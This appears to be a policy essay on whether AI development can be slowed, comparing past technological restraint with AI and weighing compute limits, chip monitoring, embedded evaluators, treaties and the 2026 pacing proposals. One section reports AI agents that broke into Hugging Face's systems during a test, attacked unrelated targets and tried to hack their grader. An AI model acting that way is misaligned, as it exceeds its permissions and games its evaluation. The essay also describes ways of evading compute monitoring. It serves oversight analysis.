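AI Impacts' biggest doubt about its own cases is whether anyone could have kept much of the value created. Faster vaccine trials would have saved the world trillions of dollars, but Pfizer would have received very little of that. AI companies expect to keep a much larger share of the value they create, so they have more to lose by stopping.

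### Five cases with rivals

Cases in which a rival could gain from someone else's restraint are a better test of the claim about AI.

**Recombinant DNA.** In July 1974 Paul Berg and other leading biologists asked colleagues worldwide to postpone certain experiments that joined DNA from different organisms. They feared, for example, that someone would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics. The pause lasted about seven months, until a conference at Asilomar in California replaced it with safety rules. Laboratories gave up some time and the chance to publish first, but the field had no products yet. No laboratory is known to have broken the pause. In 1977, however, a San Francisco team racing to clone the insulin gene used material that the new American rules did not yet allow. The journal *Science* exposed the breach within months.

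After Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep in 1997, dozens of countries banned the cloning of human babies. The United States has no federal ban. In almost thirty years, nobody has publicly shown a cloned child, though a company linked to a religious sect claimed one in 2002 without ever providing proof. Human cloning offers no obvious military advantage and little profit, and it is difficult. The Chinese team that announced cloned monkeys in 2018 put 79 embryos into 21 females to get two live births.

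The same year, after a journalist found the records of his clinical trial, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui revealed that he had edited the genes of twin girls. A Chinese court later sent him to prison. Grace points out that countries with very different cultures reached similar limits on human genetics without an explicit agreement, even though such technologies might have made them more competitive.

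The United States renounced biological weapons in 1969, when it had little need for them because it had nuclear weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975, with no inspection system. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history, with tens of thousands of staff.

In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. American officials suspected the truth, but the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. Western governments got detailed evidence of the Soviet biological weapons programme only when a senior scientist defected in 1989, and Russia admitted the programme in 1992. The Biological Weapons Convention has lasted more than fifty years, but one of its main sponsors violated it for about the first seventeen years.

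**Nuclear testing.** The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in late 1958. The pause lasted almost three years, until the Soviet Union suddenly resumed with dozens of tests in a few months. In 1963 the three countries signed a treaty that banned tests in the air, under water and in space but allowed them underground, where they were harder to detect. They gave up less than they would have under a complete ban, because they could go on developing new warheads. France and China refused to sign and tested in the air, France until 1974 and China until 1980.

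A complete ban on nuclear tests followed in 1996. It has never legally taken effect, but from mid-1998 to 2025 only North Korea is known to have carried out a nuclear explosion. Earthquake sensors around the world detected North Korea's first test, in 2006, even though it was equivalent to less than a thousand tons of TNT. By the 1990s the older nuclear powers had data from hundreds of tests and good computer simulations, so they gave up less by stopping than they would have in 1958.

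**The spread of nuclear weapons.** President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but only nine have them now. Maas counts roughly 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states started or considered, so at least 70% ended without a lasting arsenal. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them. These states gave up a powerful protection against invasion, though several could rely on American protection instead.

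The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, has helped to limit the number of nuclear states for more than half a century. It did not stop the United States and the Soviet Union from racing each other, and by the mid-1980s they had more than 60,000 warheads between them. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. Inspectors failed to discover how far Iraq's secret programme had got until after Iraq's defeat in 1991.

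In these cases, restraint lasted longest where it required little sacrifice or where others could see a violation. None of the cases involved two great powers giving up a technology that both considered decisive and either could have developed in secret.

### How well the cases fit AI

Like nuclear technology, AI needs large facilities and specialised equipment, which makes a project harder to keep secret. But AI Impacts points out that even after a data centre is found, it may be hard to tell whether it is training an AI or updating a search engine.

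Maas finds that a country or company was more likely to hold back on its own if the technology had no profitable uses before it was finished, if a single institution controlled it, or if the public disliked it. AI is already profitable enough to attract huge investment, and several companies control it. Public dislike is growing, though, as the votes against data centres showed. AI research is much too large a field for a few scientists to make it taboo.

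A single violation of an agreement not to build superintelligence could also do more harm than a violation of a nuclear treaty. The danger from nuclear power plants grows roughly in proportion to their number, but one superintelligence might endanger everyone. If so, a treaty as successful as the one on nuclear weapons would be a failure, because nine countries have nuclear weapons.

AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects cases in which people gave up something valuable because of harm that would not directly affect them. AI may be easier to restrain in one way, because superintelligence could harm whoever built it. Its builders would therefore also have a selfish reason to stop.

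The collections of cases are biased samples. Maas argues that they probably understate restraint, because historians write about weapons that exist and hardly notice those that nobody built. The collections can also overstate restraint, because someone looking for it will see it in technologies that were merely impractical, and because a secret violation looks like compliance until someone exposes it. Anyone judging the Biological Weapons Convention in 1978 would have thought it more successful than it was. A fair success rate would have to count every serious attempt to stop a technology, including those that failed.

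The hydrogen bomb is an important case in which restraint failed. In October 1949 a panel of American scientists under Robert Oppenheimer advised against developing it. President Truman ordered the work to proceed three months later, largely because he feared that the Soviet Union would build one. The Americans tested a full-scale device in 1952, and the Soviets tested a comparable design in 1955. Andrei Sakharov, one of the Soviet designers, later wrote that Stalin's government would have seen American restraint as a trick or a sign of weakness. This case fits Amodei's argument well, though the two governments never tried to negotiate a verifiable ban.

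History therefore shows that people do not always build whatever is valuable. But it gives much less reason to expect that the United States and China would both give up superintelligence if each thought it would decide who dominates the world.

### What one withdrawal changes

Superintelligence would arrive later if the actor that would have built it first withdrew, even if the others continued. Grace quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who guessed in 2022 that if DeepMind and Anthropic both backed off, Facebook's AI laboratory would destroy the world perhaps a year later. A company in fourth place would cause hardly any delay by leaving, and might even help its rivals if they hired its staff and rented its chips.

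A halt by the leading country would delay superintelligence longer if followers depend on the leader's models. Suppose the United States would reach superintelligence in two years with effective compute growing tenfold a year, and China is seven months behind. If the United States stopped and China kept growing at the same rate, superintelligence would arrive seven months later. If China's growth fell to fivefold a year because it had no American models to learn from, the delay would be about 20 months. Tighter chip controls could lengthen the delay, while theft of American models before the halt could shorten it.

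A company that leaves the race can also reduce the risk by moving its researchers to safety work. In one of Grace's models, a player faces a rival that puts all its effort into speed, and half of one player's safety work also benefits the other. An unsafe superintelligence has a 7% chance of causing doom. If the player races too, whoever wins has done no safety work. If it works only on safety, it is sure to lose, but its work lowers the risk from the rival's system to about 3.5%. In Grace's example, this reduction is worth more to the player than a chance of winning, even though the rival would use its victory somewhat less well. The result depends on the rival being willing to use the research.

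A country that withdraws can also make its rivals less afraid to stop, provided they believe it. In June 1963 Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as others didn't. The Soviet Union could check this from the fallout, and the two countries signed their test ban treaty with Britain less than two months later. Nixon's decision in 1969 to give up biological weapons had no such effect. Ken Alibek, who later helped run the Soviet programme, wrote that he and his colleagues hadn't believed it and had assumed the Americans were only hiding their work better.

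## How rivals could agree to slow down, and how far they have got

The 1963 nuclear test ban set a clear limit, fallout would reveal a violation, and any country that broke the ban could expect the others to resume testing. An agreement to slow down AI also needs a measurable limit, a way to check compliance and a consequence for breaking it. All three are harder to arrange for AI, partly because a data centre training a dangerous model looks much like one answering customers' questions.

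### What to limit

A model's abilities matter more than its size, but developers discover them only by training the model, and their tests can miss some. Most proposals therefore limit compute, which is easier to measure. Engineers measure a training run's compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations chips perform.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns for a halt to work on superintelligence, has drafted a treaty that would limit the compute used to train AI models. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that inspectors monitor training runs above 10^22 FLOP and that governments ban those above 10^24. GPT-4, released in 2023, took more than 10^25 FLOP to train, so companies could not train a new model with even a tenth of its compute.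 They could keep using existing models.

A fixed limit on training compute gets weaker every year. If the compute needed for a given performance keeps falling by two-thirds each year, in five years a run of 10^24 FLOP will achieve as much as a run 243 times larger (3^5) would today. The draft therefore also restricts research into more efficient training methods and lets a technical body change the thresholds.

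Governments could also limit the speed of progress. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published a plan to spread development over about a decade. For example, if superintelligence needed a thousand times today's effective compute, reaching it would take three years at the present tenfold annual growth. To stretch that to ten years, governments would have to hold growth to about a doubling each year. Researchers would have longer to study each generation of models, and people would still get better models sooner than under a ban.

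But a speed limit is harder to police than a ban on all large training runs, because inspectors have to tell a permitted run from one that is slightly too large or uses slightly better methods than allowed. A ten-year agreement would also have to survive at least two American presidential elections.

### Counting chips and watching data centres

Nearly all advanced AI chips come from TSMC, so inspectors could count new ones as they leave the factory. Finding chips already sold would be harder. Scher and colleagues propose combining supply-chain records, compulsory reporting, electricity data, whistleblowers, intelligence work and short-notice inspections.

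Inspectors would still miss some chips. If they missed 1% of the 20 million H100 equivalents sold by the end of 2025, 200,000 would go uncounted. An H100 performs roughly 10^15 operations a second at best, and perhaps 40% of that in training. At that rate, the uncounted chips could complete a training run of 10^25 FLOP, about the scale of GPT-4, in a day and a half.

Someone who put all those chips in one place would need nearly 300 megawatts of power, which is hard to hide. Satellites can see the buildings and power lines, and thermal cameras can detect the heat. *Article II* of a version of MIRI's draft allows each state to use such methods, along with signals and cyber intelligence, to check on the others. They reveal large sites but not what the chips inside are doing.

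Someone trying to cheat might spread the work across many small sites, because the draft lets anyone keep up to 16 H100s, worth about $500,000, outside monitored facilities. Sixteen chips would take about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP. A thousand such clusters working together could do it in about two days if they lost no time exchanging data, though today they would lose a lot. Better methods of training across distant sites would make this kind of cheating easier, so the draft also restricts research on those methods.

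### Checking training runs

A cluster of 100,000 H100s would need only about seven hours to pass the 10^24 limit, so yearly inspections would be too infrequent. Scher and colleagues propose giving inspectors continuous physical access to the chips until engineers have developed tamper-resistant monitors to build into them.

According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the draft, the developer of a training run between the two thresholds would submit its code, its data and an estimate of the compute. American and Chinese inspectors on site would both have to approve the run, and the technical body could pause it if something looked alarming. Inspectors could also restrict how fast chips exchange data, because large training runs need very fast connections.

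Post-training is harder to detect. A model that learns by trial and error uses much of its compute to produce answers, just as it does when it serves customers. The draft sets a lower limit of 10^23 FLOP for post-training, but inspectors would still have to tell this training apart from customer use.

A less intrusive system could start within one country. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests that data centres report how their customers use them and that an international agency monitor each country's rules. Countries would also sign an agreement on advanced chips, modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Usage reports would expose a company that rented a huge cluster for training, but they depend on the operator's honesty, which is a problem when the developer owns the data centre.

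None of these checks would reveal a better algorithm developed with few chips. To find such work, Scher and colleagues would rely on intelligence gathering, whistleblowers and interviews with researchers, because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, few enough to monitor. This method would fail if AI systems did the research, because inspectors could interview every human researcher and still miss it.

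### Evaluators inside the companies

Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside an AI company with roughly the access of an employee. They can see things that satellites can't, such as how the company uses its unreleased models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) describes one such team working in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. For its report on the speed of Anthropic's research, METR conducted about fifteen staff interviews and took no payment, according to Bot Mutiny. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff.

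Evaluators with this much access can disagree with the company. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models it had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe. But the review considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, a judgment nobody could have made from public models alone.

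Anthropic removed most of the key evidence from METR's report on Anthropic's research speed. METR was allowed to disclose the removal, and listed which kinds of important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know that evidence is missing, but a rival deciding whether to trust Anthropic would have to take METR's word for what that evidence contains.

A few evaluators could also miss a project that managers hid from them, and each outsider with access adds another way for information to leak. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys, though the key only worked for public models.

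It is also unclear who should do this work. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Besides METR, Anthropic is using SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up embedded evaluation. Accenture makes money by helping businesses adopt AI, so outsiders may find its independence harder to judge than METR's. Anthropic acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it, and no settled way to fund them.

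Evaluators are most useful for agreements between companies that answer to the same government, because the United States and China are unlikely to let each other's evaluators or officials into companies such as Anthropic and DeepSeek.

### Three ways to enforce a limit

GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, proposed in 2023 that companies pause together when one of them discovers a danger. MIRI wants a treaty between governments. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, relies on the threat of sabotage.

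| Proposal | Limit | Check | Cost of breaking it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GovAI's coordinated pausing | No further work of the kind that produced a dangerous model | Safety tests, perhaps by a shared auditor | Public criticism, or legal penalties in the strictest version |
| MIRI's treaty | 10^24 FLOP, and no research towards superintelligence | Monitored chips, inspections and spying | Sanctions and, as a last resort, attack |
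| *Superintelligence Strategy* | No bid to dominate the world with AI | Mainly spying | Sabotage |

Under **coordinated pausing**, a scheme Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett worked out for GovAI, developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails a test, its developer pauses the relevant work and notifies the others, who pause similar work. They all resume once they have adequate safeguards. Companies could do this voluntarily, sign an agreement, let one auditor test everyone's models, or be required by law to take part.

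The voluntary version had a kind of trial in August 2026, when OpenAI paused some of its work because of Astra but Anthropic kept training. Competition law is another obstacle, because rivals that agree to hold back their products can look like a cartel. The scheme also starts only after a model fails a test, so it does not protect against dangers the tests miss.

MIRI's draft treaty would put the United States and China in charge of an executive council that decides unanimously. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up. A pause by both countries might last a couple of years before someone elsewhere caught up. The two governments would therefore press other countries to join, using export controls, sanctions and access to AI infrastructure. The restrictions could stay in place for decades, until researchers had shown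 for years that they could solve the problems of controlling AI.

The council must approve short-notice inspections unanimously, so either government could apparently block an inspection of its own sites. The other would then have to rely on its spies. A state must give twelve months' notice to withdraw, and during that time the others may make sure it can't go on to build superintelligence. It is hard to see how they could stop a nuclear power that refused to cooperate.

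Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist. The agreement would also destroy much of the value investors see in frontier companies, which could sell their existing models but not develop better ones. Scher and colleagues reply that political will can appear suddenly after a crisis or a near miss, and that governments will then need a draft ready.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that states can already stop one another from dominating the world with AI by threatening sabotage. If one state tried, its rivals could hack its training runs, attack its power supply or, as a last resort, bomb its data centres. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence. It requires less trust than a treaty, because each state only has to believe that its rivals would act in their own interest.

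The analogy with nuclear deterrence has a serious flaw, because nuclear retaliation follows an attack that everyone can see, whereas a saboteur has to act before the rival succeeds and must guess how close it is. Even METR, working inside Anthropic, could give only a wide range for the company's pace, and spies would usually know less. A government might therefore attack a harmless project or wait too long. If copies of the model survived elsewhere, destroying the chips would only delay the rival.

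Hendrycks and his co-authors recommend keeping data centres away from cities, so that an attack on one would be less likely to start a war. But most of the large ones under construction in the United States are close to a city. The threat of attack might work better if it were used to enforce a treaty, because each side would at least know from the published limit what could provoke an attack. MIRI's draft also permits force, but only in an emergency or after other methods have failed, and the council would review whether it had been necessary.

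### The call to slow down

In July 2026 AI workers petitioned for slower development. The same month, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test. By Amodei's account, they attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group's success and tried to hack the "grader" that scored their work. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small. But the incident gave investigators an actual loss of control to examine instead of a predicted one, and METR's president submitted testimony about it to the US Senate.

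Amodei gave it as one of his two reasons for publishing *We Must Pace the Frontier* on September 12. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm could use a network of hijacked computers to take over the whole internet. His other reason was that AI had begun to speed up its own development. In 2023 he had seen little point in a pause, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones. He argued that today's models are capable enough to study.

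By pacing he meant that companies should take long enough to make each model safe and let outsiders confirm it, not that they should stop training. He proposed three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Every frontier company admits embedded evaluators.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where competition law gets in the way.
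3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed only to the first step. Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace the frontier and promised to give outside evaluators access. Elon Musk, whose company rents data-centre capacity to Anthropic, wrote "Dario is right", as Berkowitz reported. Demis Hassabis, now the chair of Google DeepMind, also endorsed the idea. In a trust game, such statements can make each side more confident that the others would join a slowdown. But a company that intended to keep racing could easily make them too.

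### The White House Accord

On September 29 President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia took part. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, companies that train and deploy frontier models are to set up four layers of control:

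- controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, and keep it from hacking other systems
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives all the reports and makes sure that someone fixes the problems

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The Accord mentions that laws might eventually be needed but creates none. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves.

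The Accord therefore provides for checks but sets no limit on the speed or scale of the companies' training, and the only penalty for breaking it is embarrassment. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, objects that the Accord lets the companies define the scope of their own oversight. It still went further than Amodei's essay in one respect, by getting Meta and Nvidia to accept the principle of outside audits.

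*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reported that Amodei called the Accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility. On the day of the signing, OpenAI announced a range of more independent AI products. It also said it would delay its stock-market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions", though it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors.

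A law could supply the missing penalty. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a proposal from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, would require companies to tell the government confidentially how far they had automated their own research. If that and other safeguards failed to prevent a serious threat, the government could ask the courts to halt a system's development, internal deployment or use by customers. Including internal deployment is important because a rule that covered only public releases would miss the models that do the research.

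### Talks between Trump and Xi

The American and Chinese governments have agreed on less than the companies have. In May the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two governments would set up a protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists and other rogue actors, according to GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks*. Both governments can support that without slowing down. After Trump hosted Xi Jinping in September, the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

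They met again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, and China's account said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Bessent added that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) noted that no written statement released after the talks included this.

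If a swarm of agents escaped from an American company and attacked Chinese computers, a quick explanation through an incident channel might keep Beijing from treating the attack as an act of war. MIRI also considers such contacts useful preparation for a treaty. It suggests that the two governments first renounce certain uses of AI, such as attacks on critical infrastructure, and track their own chips. They would then open secure channels and warn each other of major training runs, and only after that negotiate limits they can verify. The 2026 talks produced a channel but no stated limit on training.

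### Amodei's speed limits

On November 30 Amodei published a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which outlined a possible law. The law would require risk assessments, testing, audits and embedded evaluators, and would set speed limits to pace the frontier as a whole and prevent full recursive self-improvement.

The speed limit is a waiting period between training a new frontier model and using it to improve the next one. Amodei proposes that the law require 60 to 90 days, according to Michael Parekh's *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (2026). Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait on its own, and has delayed the pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. A waiting period is easy to define, and an evaluator with access to the company's computer logs could check whether the company had observed it.

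The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks a 14-day wait is absurdly short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes that six more generations of Claude would be enough to reach a dangerous level once self-improvement takes off. Waiting 14 days for each generation would add up to 12 weeks.

Even that overstates the delay, because researchers can keep working with the previous model while they wait. If each new model makes research 20% faster, going without it for 14 days sets progress back by only a little over two days, or two weeks over six generations. If each new model doubles the speed of research, the delay rises to seven days per generation, or six weeks in all. The wait therefore slows development most when self-improvement is strongest, which is sensible. But a 14-day wait doesn't slow development much, and even a 90-day wait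 would set it back by only 15 days per generation if each model makes research 20% faster.

Amodei calls the 14 days a small first step and an experiment. They may be more useful as a test of whether such a rule can work than as a delay. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading after the announcement, which suggests investors didn't expect these measures to harm the company much.

### What the companies changed

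Most of what the companies did in 2026 to slow down was voluntary and brief, and several of them released stronger models afterwards.

| Company | What its leaders said | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Called for pacing in September and for legal speed limits in November | Admitted METR and other evaluators, adopted a 14-day wait and delayed pre-training by at least six weeks |
| OpenAI | Agreed in September to pace the frontier and promised access for evaluators | Paused some training in August, before Amodei's essay, and began releasing Astra on September 3 |
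| Google | Hassabis endorsed pacing and the company signed the Accord | Published its safety report on the new Gemini 4 Argon in October |

Anthropic made the clearest change by letting in outside evaluators, although METR had begun its work there on August 12, a month before the essay. Ten days after the essay, METR published its test results for a new model, Claude Opus 5.5. In mid-November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which the independent tester Artificial Analysis ranked second to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). So the two companies that had most publicly agreed to slow down were still selling the world's two strongest public models.

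Amodei never proposed to stop releases, so releasing a model doesn't by itself break a promise to pace development. A better test is how fast the models improve. At METR's central estimate of 1.9 times the old pace, even if all progress at Anthropic had stopped during its six-week delay, the other 46 weeks of the year would bring about 1.7 times as much progress as a full year used to. So far, the slowdown is much smaller than the acceleration that prompted it.

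### Objections to pacing

Some critics think the plan protects the companies that are already ahead. According to Berkowitz, the investor Chamath Palihapitiya wrote that it would stop open-source AI and concentrate power in Anthropic. Karpf points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive proposed to set the pace, and asks whether the industry should regulate itself at all.

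A limit that applies only at the frontier would hurt the leaders most, because followers could catch up. Testing requirements would be harder on small companies, which can less easily afford them, and on developers that publish their weights, because they can't promise to withdraw a model that proves dangerous. The law could exempt small developers, but it could hardly exempt an open-weight model as capable as the best closed ones. Karpf's complaint is mainly an argument for letting a government set the pace, and he agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse.

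Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, objected that a halt would give China the lead. This is a strong objection to an indefinite American halt, but pacing would use up the lead more slowly. If China is seven months behind and keeps its present pace, the United States could develop AI at half speed for about 14 months before China drew level, or for longer if Chinese progress also slowed. Johnson's objection would still apply to pacing that continued for years without an agreement with Beijing.

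The Chinese state newspaper Global Times argued that the plan was meant to contain China. It has some reason to think so, because Amodei wants the United States to seek coordination with China while keeping its export controls. Anthropic's head of public policy also responded to his first essay by calling for a ban on selling the most advanced chips to China. In effect, China would have to accept limits on AI while still short of the means to build it.

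That suggests Beijing would want something in return for a slowdown, though it doesn't show that a slowdown would be bad for China, whose own security ministry has warned about the dangers of AI. The United States could offer to sell China more chips if they contained monitors that both governments could read. China would get more compute, and Washington could verify how it was used. But Chinese officials would have to trust the monitors, and in 2025 they summoned Nvidia to explain suspected "backdoors" in a chip it sold to China.
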